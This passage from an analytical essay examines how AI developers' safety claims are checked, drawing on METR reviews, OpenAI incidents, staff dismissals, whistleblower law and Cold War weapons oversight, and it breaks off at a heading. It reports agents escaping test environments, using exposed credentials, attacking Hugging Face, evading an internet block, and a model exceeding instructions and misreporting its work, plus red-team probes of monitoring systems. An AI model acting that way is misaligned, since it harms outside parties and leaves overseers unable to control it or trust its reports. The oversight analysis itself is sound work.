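Eight months later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR query access to the final model and to a version with its guardrails removed, and let METR read the raw reasoning text. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

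METR published that summary on 26 June, the same day that agents in one of OpenAI's own tests took administrator control of the software server. Outsiders could not have discovered this by querying a finished model. A developer's safety report can be accurate about the model that outsiders test and still omit what the developer's models are doing on its own network.

Anthropic has put several of its risk reports through outside review. METR published reviews of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report appeared on 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. The public waited at least seven weeks for each of the last three reviews, though Anthropic may have seen the comments earlier. A review published that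 late can correct the record or improve the next report, but it would be of little use to a director who has to approve a launch this week.

Reviewers have also tested developers' safeguards directly. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses, which METR reported in October.

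These results are weak evidence about motivated reasoning, because both companies would have wanted to find the holes before an agent did. They are better evidence that a second team, even one or two people working for three weeks, tries things the first team didn't think of.

### Incidents without an outside victim

Few incidents can be compared with a developer's own account, and those that can are unusual. The Hugging Face attack became public because its victim noticed it and announced it, five days after the break-in began. No victim publicly reported the earlier misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. On 13 May, an agent in training used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to set up their own space on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack. It described both events in its report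 of 26 August, about three months later.

Known incidents can be misleading if some kinds become public more often than others. Hypothetically, if ten incidents reach outside networks and 40 stay inside the company, and the public learns of 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, it learns of 12 incidents. Two-thirds of those involve an outside victim, although only a fifth of all the incidents did. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the known cases can't show what share of developers' safety reports are wrong.

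AI developers' own safety reports can't be used to rank the developers, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more incidents, and look worse, than one that doesn't. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes from test environments and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

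For now, the developer decides how to classify an incident. Gear Live (2026), a small technology site, reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed another case, in which agents left a test environment and took over an obscure German wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI called it "an instance of misalignment" rather than a security breach, and said it was working on a framework for disclosing such events. The label could matter a good deal if the company must report breaches but not misalignment.

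A secret project would probably disclose fewer incidents than any of these companies. It would give no conference talks and would have no outside investigators except any cleared in advance. If its agents attacked an outside company, the victim might publish an account of the attack without learning who was behind it, and the project might not learn that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection by contacting Hugging Face about stolen credentials, which a secret project could hardly do without revealing itself.

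Missing records would also be harder to detect. The investigators at OpenAI could estimate that they had only 30% of the activity because they had two separate records, the messages and the transcripts, and could check one against the other. A director who receives a single set of test logs from the builders has nothing to compare it with, so she couldn't tell a file with 30% of the evidence from a complete one.

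## Who can stop a deployment

An accurate warning does nothing unless somebody acts on it. In the earlier Bayesian example, an honest test raised an alarm for 1,800 of the 2,000 hazardous models. If directors act on a third of the alarms, they launch 1,400 hazardous models, including 1,200 that the test flagged. Cutting the test's miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce that total only to 1,340. Acting on half of the original test's alarms would reduce it to 1,100.

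### Five powers

Imagine that three weeks before launch, an evaluator in a secret project finds that the model sometimes breaks out of its test environment. To have a real chance of changing the decision, he needs five powers:

- He can see the model and the test records, so the builders can't dismiss his warning as a guess.
- He can demand more tests, and gets the computers and staff time to run them.
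- He can delay the launch until those tests are finished.
- He can take the result directly to the top decision-maker, without the builders' managers rewriting it first.
- He can keep his job and his clearance afterwards.

An evaluator who can delay the launch but can't demand tests will have no new evidence when the delay ends. If evaluators can take concerns directly to the director but have no job protection, they may lose their jobs the first time they do so.

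An evaluator with these powers also has an incentive to be too cautious, because people will blame him for a disaster but probably not for a month's delay. A project could reasonably limit how long he can hold up a launch alone, provided someone other than the builders decides what happens next.

A safety team's place in the organisation matters too. In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, says that a safety team in a policy or research department has to be "invited to the product table". Her own team was an engineering unit in the main product group, which she thinks works better. But such a team usually answers to the same managers as the builders. Chowdhury's team was also easy to remove, and didn't survive Elon Musk's takeover.

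### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra processors between quarterly budgets. These people said that the vice president of research, Bob McGrew, delivered the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

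The promise was vague enough to make any breach hard to prove. One of the six said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that supply had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

The Superalignment dispute shows how managers can leave a safety team in place, with its access to models intact, and still prevent much of its work. An evaluator with the right to demand 300 more test runs would have the same problem if the builders controlled the computers. The dispute wasn't about a veto, since Superalignment did research and didn't approve launches.

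The team depended on its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, for access to OpenAI's leadership. He was a co-founder of the company and sat on its board. In November 2023 he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever then left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after this, and that without Sutskever nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

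Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted rigorous testing of the models under development, and put less weight on theoretical work about future ones. This is a defensible approach to safety research, but it doesn't explain why the company promised the computing power.

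### A test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and had used the process for GPT-4.

OpenAI's board may not have reviewed GPT-4 before the public first used it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which relays an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

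Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in these tests, then confirmed it after the investigation appeared. In 2023, a spokesperson had told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That statement could be true of the first tests but omit the later ones.

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 but not the claim that the company bypassed the safety board. The second-hand account also doesn't explain how OpenAI could have advised against the test if its leaders didn't know about it. Perhaps more junior staff gave the advice.

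If the account is right, the safety board had formal power to delay the launch, but Microsoft had the model and the servers. A secret project could make approval harder to skip by configuring its machines to run only files that the evaluator has digitally signed. Somebody other than the builders would have to control that setting, or the builders could switch it off.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

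A developer can also bind itself in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an early version implied that Anthropic would pause if its models' abilities outran its evidence that they were safe. By 2025, the policy let the company lower its own requirements if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

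The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, a less careful one may reach the dangerous technology first. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead.

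But the new condition makes an evaluator's job harder. Under an unconditional pledge, he only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now he may also have to show that the company is far enough ahead of its rivals to stop, which has nothing to do with the model he tested. In a secret state project, he probably wouldn't have the intelligence reports on those rivals, and the builders would have an incentive to believe that a rival was close.

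Anthropic still paused some work voluntarily after the pledge was gone. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But people warning its leaders could no longer cite the pledge as a written rule.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

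OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, added that the breach went beyond what they had described and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns". The company also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It gave no further details, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also noted.

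Balesni and Korbak both said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

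OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the investigation. OpenAI began looking for a leaker after The Information claimed on 1 September that its new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

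Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of the messaging app, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. A company has good reason to protect its model designs, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Managers may also enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have criticised them. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism, which counts against the researchers' account. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI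 did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Before they were dismissed, the three had some of the five powers. Korbak helped to investigate the agents and argued internally that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Both men lost their jobs despite their access to evidence or senior people.

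Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account were completely true, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. The researchers' letter therefore asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

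OpenAI said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are better evidence. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors.

The terms gave the assessors less freedom to talk to staff than an employee has. According to thezvi, they have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system and can speak only to certain people. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

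OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### When OpenAI did stop

OpenAI also stopped its own work several times in 2026, which is evidence that safety warnings there had some effect. For a secret project, it matters whether OpenAI stopped because someone inside had the authority to insist or because the public was watching.

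| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What the public already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, after agents took over a server on 5 July | Two days | Nothing about the agents |
| Training of its latest models for deployment, as announced on 18 August | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, by 25 September | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | The attack, and agents probing US government websites |
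| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported on 28 September | Release shelved | The same incidents |

Axios and OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* give the August dates. The pause came about a month after Hugging Face announced the attack. The stop in early July, when no outsider knew about the agents, lasted only two days. Publicity may explain the difference, but breaking into another company is also more serious, and by August OpenAI knew far more about what its agents had done.

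News reports disagree about what caused the September pause. Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work. The Associated Press linked the pause to the agents that had probed government websites during the summer. If Press Trust of India's account is right, an internal alarm was enough to stop a run, and somebody at OpenAI had the authority to act on it.

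OpenAI's shelved release is the best evidence that internal tests can change a decision. OpenAI shelved the model without waiting for it to harm someone outside the company. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

However, a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. OpenAI's commercial interest may have favored the same decision as its safety tests, especially after a summer in which another incident would have been very damaging. A harder test of an evaluator's authority would be a model that customers wanted and that worked as advertised, but was dangerous for some other reason.

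These reports attribute the decisions to OpenAI as a company, so it's unclear whether its evaluators could have insisted on those decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all of its safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation can bring in fresh views, but a leader who expects to return to an ordinary job when the term ends may hesitate to anger the people who will assign that job.

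A secret project couldn't count on publicity to prompt a pause. If the pressure in August came mostly from outside, the same staff with the same evidence, working in secret, might have stopped for two days instead of two weeks.

### Resigning from a secret project

OpenAI's internal critics could at least leave and explain why. But until 2024, the company threatened in its exit agreements to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast of a secret AGI project opened this discussion, gave up his equity to be free to speak, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

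The three researchers fired in 2026 published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day. Neither side proved its case, but journalists could question both, and other AI researchers could judge the letter's recommendations.

A cleared employee can't resign and then explain why in public, because her non-disclosure agreement still applies after she leaves and her reason for leaving may be classified. She could say that she had resigned, but not that the model had tried to copy its weights or that her manager had removed a test from the report. She could go to prison for disclosing either, whereas Kokotajlo lost money for speaking.

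She can't take the evidence with her either. If she describes the problem from memory, the project can deny it or refuse to comment, and no outside expert can examine the transcripts. Even asking an expert whether her interpretation is reasonable could be a crime if the question reveals classified details.

Her resignation may also make the next launch easier. Suppose six of the 30 people on an access list have serious doubts about the model. If three of them resign, the doubters fall from 20% of the group to 11%, and the project's managers choose the replacements.

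Managers can get a similar result without firing anyone. They can decide that the employee's task is finished, which ends her need to know and her access to the model. They can also question her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful report, but she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision.

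### Lawful routes for cleared staff

US law gives employees with security clearances several ways to report a problem without leaking it. One is to go to an inspector general, an official inside a government agency who can investigate complaints and examine classified records. The employee could then bypass the builders' managers, and a good inspector could preserve the test logs before anyone deleted them.

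An inspector general can recommend that an agency stop a launch but can't order it to. The defence secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds, though the law requires notice to Congress. Inspectors general may lack the expertise to interpret a model's activations, and their jobs aren't secure either. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. Under the original act, the complaint normally goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it on, so a complaint filed three weeks before launch could reach the committees on launch day.

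The Act excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An employee who reports that somebody falsified a test has a fairly clear case, but one who thinks a 5% risk of disaster is too high, when the director thinks it is acceptable, may be told that this is a policy disagreement.

Officials have also disagreed about what counts as urgent. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back at first, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the definition of urgent. Congress received the complaint only after the dispute became public, and a similar dispute within a secret AI project might never become public.

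For some special access programmes, the defence secretary can limit reporting to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Those few politicians could ask questions and threaten the programme's budget, but they might have no cleared AI expert to help them understand the answers.

Many of the people building a state's AI model would probably work for a contractor. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 protects contractors' employees from retaliation when they report, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to certain officials. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Congress made part of this protection permanent in 2016, but adds that an AI danger may be hard to describe so specifically. An engineer may have good reason to fear that a model will resist control, yet be unable to say when or how it will cause harm, or to whom.

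One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a report would make a catastrophe less likely. This would suit AI better, although it would also protect more people whose reports are mistaken.

The 2013 Act also generally excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies, for which Congress added separate protection in 2018. An inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate a claim of retaliation, so an employee might win her job back six months after the model she warned about went into use. None of these protections gives her the power to delay the deployment.

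### Dissent inside the project

A formal dissent process can deal with technical disagreements that don't involve misconduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one for "differing professional opinions". An employee who thinks the agency has misjudged a safety problem can submit the case to a panel of three people, who should ideally have the relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the final decision.

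Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a government AGI project because it requires somebody to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only require managers to hear the dissent. She also suggests letting a surrogate argue the case so the dissenter can stay anonymous.

Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a project of a few dozen people, because colleagues could often guess who had run a particular test. Finding three independent experts would also be hard if everyone who understood the model had helped to build it. The nuclear commission can find independent experts more easily because its staff regulate plants that other organisations own. It is also uncertain whether the law protects people who use dissent channels. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called the question "untested".

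A panel also takes time, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a faster route for emergencies, modelled on CRITIC, a system US agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version would send a warning to the president and several teams in the project at the same time, making it harder for one manager to hold it back.

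She would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. Senior staff would take turns being the one person who carries out these orders, and whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it learned to manipulate people. The employee who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the project's audit and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from a board.

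Toyota gives its factory workers a comparable power, letting anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault. A mistaken stop there usually does little harm, but the leaders of an AI project who believe they are in a race may see every lost hour as a danger. They may also worry that a spy would use the power to sabotage the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore considers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause, and the audit or risk team must answer quickly. This would protect the project from a saboteur, but it might be too slow if the model was already escaping. Requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit a saboteur and still let a junior engineer stop the run before explaining why.

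## How classified weapons programmes handled the same conflict

In secret weapons programmes, as in a secret AI project, the people who know most about the system usually want it to go ahead. Official inquiries in the United States have reconstructed two such cases. The managers of a naval aircraft programme kept reporting good news while its costs ran out of control, and nuclear weapons stayed in service for years after engineers had found ways to make them safer. Congress has created two permanent bodies to check this kind of work, but the government has since cut the staff of one and restricted the other's access.

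### The A-12

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber that would fly from aircraft carriers. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) notes that the A-12 was a special access programme from the beginning. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988. They promised a first flight in June 1990 and agreed to cover any costs above $4.777 billion.

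The companies had reason to sound optimistic, because the Navy paid them as work progressed and would pay less if anyone officially forecast an overrun. The Navy's managers also wanted the aircraft, which was naval aviation's top priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

Anyone with the companies' monthly cost reports could check their optimism using a simple ratio:

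cost performance index = budgeted value of finished work / actual cost of that work

By late 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71, meaning each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. The target cost was about $4 billion, so at that rate the whole job would cost about $5.6 billion (4 / 0.71). An analyst can do this calculation without knowing anything about stealth technology.

Several people saw the overrun coming.

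| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst estimated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by up to $200 million | The programme manager reported a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun | The warning went no further after the Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed with it |
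| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst, projected an overrun of at least $1 billion | The acquisition chief relied on assurances from the Navy and the companies |
| May 1990 | The companies told the programme manager that they would very probably exceed the ceiling | His superiors decided not to tell the Navy's own acquisition chief |

Abba (2026), then the senior analyst in Christle's office, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office routinely checked such figures on large contracts but had no access to the A-12's. The Navy already sent the reports to the defence secretary's staff every quarter, but special access rules limited who could read them. Christle's office got access on 26 March 1990, during a review of four major aircraft. Within a day or two, he had compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and reached his $1 billion estimate.

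John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, heard the estimate on 4 April. He asked the heads of the two companies for their view, and on 17 April he passed their view on to the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, without mentioning that his own staff disagreed. Cheney had heard about a possible overrun at two briefings, but nobody had stressed it. On 26 April Cheney announced that the programme would continue and mentioned no obstacle to finishing it under the contract.

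In May, the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, recommended a candid briefing for Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief. Rear Admiral John Calvert didn't want to bring Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann might impose a solution that Calvert disliked. Calvert told Elberfeld to reduce the briefing to a two-page paper. The paper was then cut to one page, and finally Calvert told him not to bring it. Elberfeld kept quiet at the meeting, which was about buying the first production aircraft.

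The Navy ordered six of the aircraft on 31 May for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies admitted that they would miss the first-flight date, exceed the contract's price ceiling by more than they could absorb and fail to meet some specifications. Nobody could tell Cheney what it would cost to finish the aircraft. He refused to bail the companies out, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991.

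### How much the secrecy mattered

Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led an official inquiry that reported in November 1990. He concluded that the existing controls would have exposed the problem if people had operated them properly. The sequence of warnings supports his conclusion. People with access raised the alarm in 1989, and after Betti heard Christle's estimate, eight weeks passed before the companies revealed the overrun. Ordinary optimism and a reluctance to give superiors bad news explain most of the failure.

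But secrecy made it worse by keeping Christle's office from seeing the figures for the contract's first 26 months. Once he had them, he needed only a day or two to find the problem. With earlier access, he would probably have noticed it in the autumn of 1989, when the cost index was deteriorating, and Cheney could have had the estimate months before he spoke to Congress.

The access rules had kept Christle from seeing the A-12 data until late, which also made him easier to ignore. According to Abba, Navy officials found his presentation "compelling" but pointed out how recently he had seen the data. Betti considered him very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. A secret AI project that admits a second team a few weeks before launch would give its builders the same excuse to ignore that team's findings.

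Security rules could give a company control over its reviewers' notes. In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to leave their notes with the company for a security check. One set went missing, and the company then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected to any procedure that gives a contractor control over government overseers' notes. She also recommended that Defense Secretary Cheney examine oversight of special access programmes in general.

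Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the A-12 disaster, alongside protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and over-optimistic companies. Information about the A-12 often passed by word of mouth, which left less for a later reviewer to check. But secrecy alone doesn't seem to have been enough to cause a disaster. Christle examined several special access programmes in the same review, and Betti reported only the A-12, of the four major aircraft, as a cost risk.

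The inquiries also had conflicts of interest. Betti chose three people from his own organisation, including Christle, for Beach's team, which judged Betti's conduct appropriate. The inspector general, who didn't work for Betti, found that he had "erred" by accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the companies show what was wrong with Christle's analysis. Betti resigned two weeks later. Abba, who worked under Betti, still thinks the inspector general's finding was unfair.

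### Nuclear weapons with known faults

The A-12's overrun was bound to come out, if only because the aircraft couldn't fly on the promised date. But a safety fault in a nuclear warhead may cause no trouble for decades, so people can put off fixing it.

In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance that a warhead would detonate by accident. The limit was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and one in a million in a plane crash, fire or other accident.

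Sandia National Laboratory, which integrates US warheads with the systems that carry them, developed a way to meet the second limit in 1972. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) describes how it works. Two switches, called strong links, isolate the electrical parts that fire the weapon. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other when the weapon moves as it would in a real flight. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat either switch less than once in a thousand times, which gives:

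1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This works only if the two switches fail independently. If the second failed in one of every hundred accidents that defeated the first, the combined risk would be one in 100,000, ten times the limit. The design therefore includes a weak link, a part that is needed for detonation and breaks in a fire before the switches do.

The military introduced the system in 1977, but by the start of 1990 only about half the US stockpile had it. The improvement programme had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new weapons. Officials also kept older weapons unmodified because they expected to replace them.

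One of these was the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while standing ready for take-off. Warnings dating back to 1974 described how a fire on board could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Cheney took the missile off those bombers in June 1990, after the concerns had become public.

### What the Drell panel could see

That same month, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of US nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel. The other members were Charles Townes of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

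The energy secretary promised full cooperation. The panel received formal briefings, visited a submarine base and a bomber base, and drew on earlier reviews, including classified material. It reported in December 1990, with a secret section on individual weapons. The public report describes no tests by the panel. The panel said that the data needed for a credible safety analysis of some weapons didn't exist.

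The panel could also use new technical results. Faster computers had recently let researchers simulate an accidental detonation in three dimensions, and the simulations showed that the older two-dimensional models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Some warheads were more dangerous than experts had believed. A panel that saw only the older safety reports would have missed this, even if the people who wrote them had been completely honest.

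Official reviews in 1985 and 1988 had already criticised slow progress on safety. The 1985 group found it "distressing" that the government had identified technical improvements in 1973 but hadn't begun modifying weapons until 1984. Drell's panel partly blamed the way the government organised its safety reviews. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main review groups, and most of their members usually reported to that service. Another safety committee had a one-star admiral as chair and some two-star members. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

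These reviewers had clearances and access to the weapons, but they weren't independent of the people who wanted the weapons. The panel recommended a red team for each weapon, a group that would look for faults and include no one from the development team. If the two teams couldn't agree, the red team could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted to require designers to prove that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

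A decision about the Trident II missile shows why the choice of reviewer matters. In 1983 officials could have used an explosive in its warheads that was much harder to set off by accident. But it was heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant less powerful warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. The officials judged the safety benefit minor and chose performance. The panel thought the risk uncertain enough to justify reviewing the decision before the government built more, though it didn't say the officials were wrong.

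The panel's effect is hard to judge. The SRAM-A had come off alert before the panel reported. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (about 1995) that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely by retiring older weapons. The end of the Cold War would have led to many of those retirements anyway.

The panel's independence also had limits. Its members weren't responsible for the stockpile, but Foster had run a weapons laboratory, and the panel called for safety research that would bring the laboratories more work. The panel described nuclear weapons science as a narrow specialty concentrated in a few contractors and laboratories. Outside reviewers who can judge such secret work have often worked in these programmes themselves.

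### The Pentagon's test office

Beach and Drell investigated after things had gone wrong, but Congress has also created reviewers who are supposed to be there throughout. In 1983 it set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to advise the defence secretary on weapons tests, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains. Members worried that the armed services weren't testing weapons adequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed.

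The office oversees operational tests, which show whether a weapon would be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications. By law it must do so for all major weapons programmes, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO. The director can also designate other programmes for oversight, so the services can't decide alone which weapons the office examines. The office's influence comes from its advice to the secretary and its annual report.

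The office is part of the Pentagon, however, and the defence secretary can cut its staff. Pete Hegseth did so in May 2025 with the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

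Hegseth's order reduced the Pentagon's testing office from 94 people to 46, according to figures in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It also stopped the office from hiring the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. The office still had to oversee every major programme, so each remaining employee would have about twice as much to cover. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that put the cut to the testing office's budget at 80%.

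The cuts also raised military officers' share of the staff from at most about an eighth to about a third. The office had 82 civilians and so at most 12 officers. Afterwards it would have 30 civilians, 15 officers and a senior leader. Officers may later need a promotion from a service whose weapons they have criticised. Drell's panel found the same problem in nuclear safety reviews. Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, who came from the Navy's own test organisation, to run the office. Quade would know the work well, but he would be overseeing tests by former colleagues.

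Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to the Pentagon's weapons testing office could get weapons into service faster, at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). If the office was duplicating the armed services' own tests, the loss might be small. The Senate asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into the changes. GAO published *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) 13 months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts.

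### The nuclear facilities board

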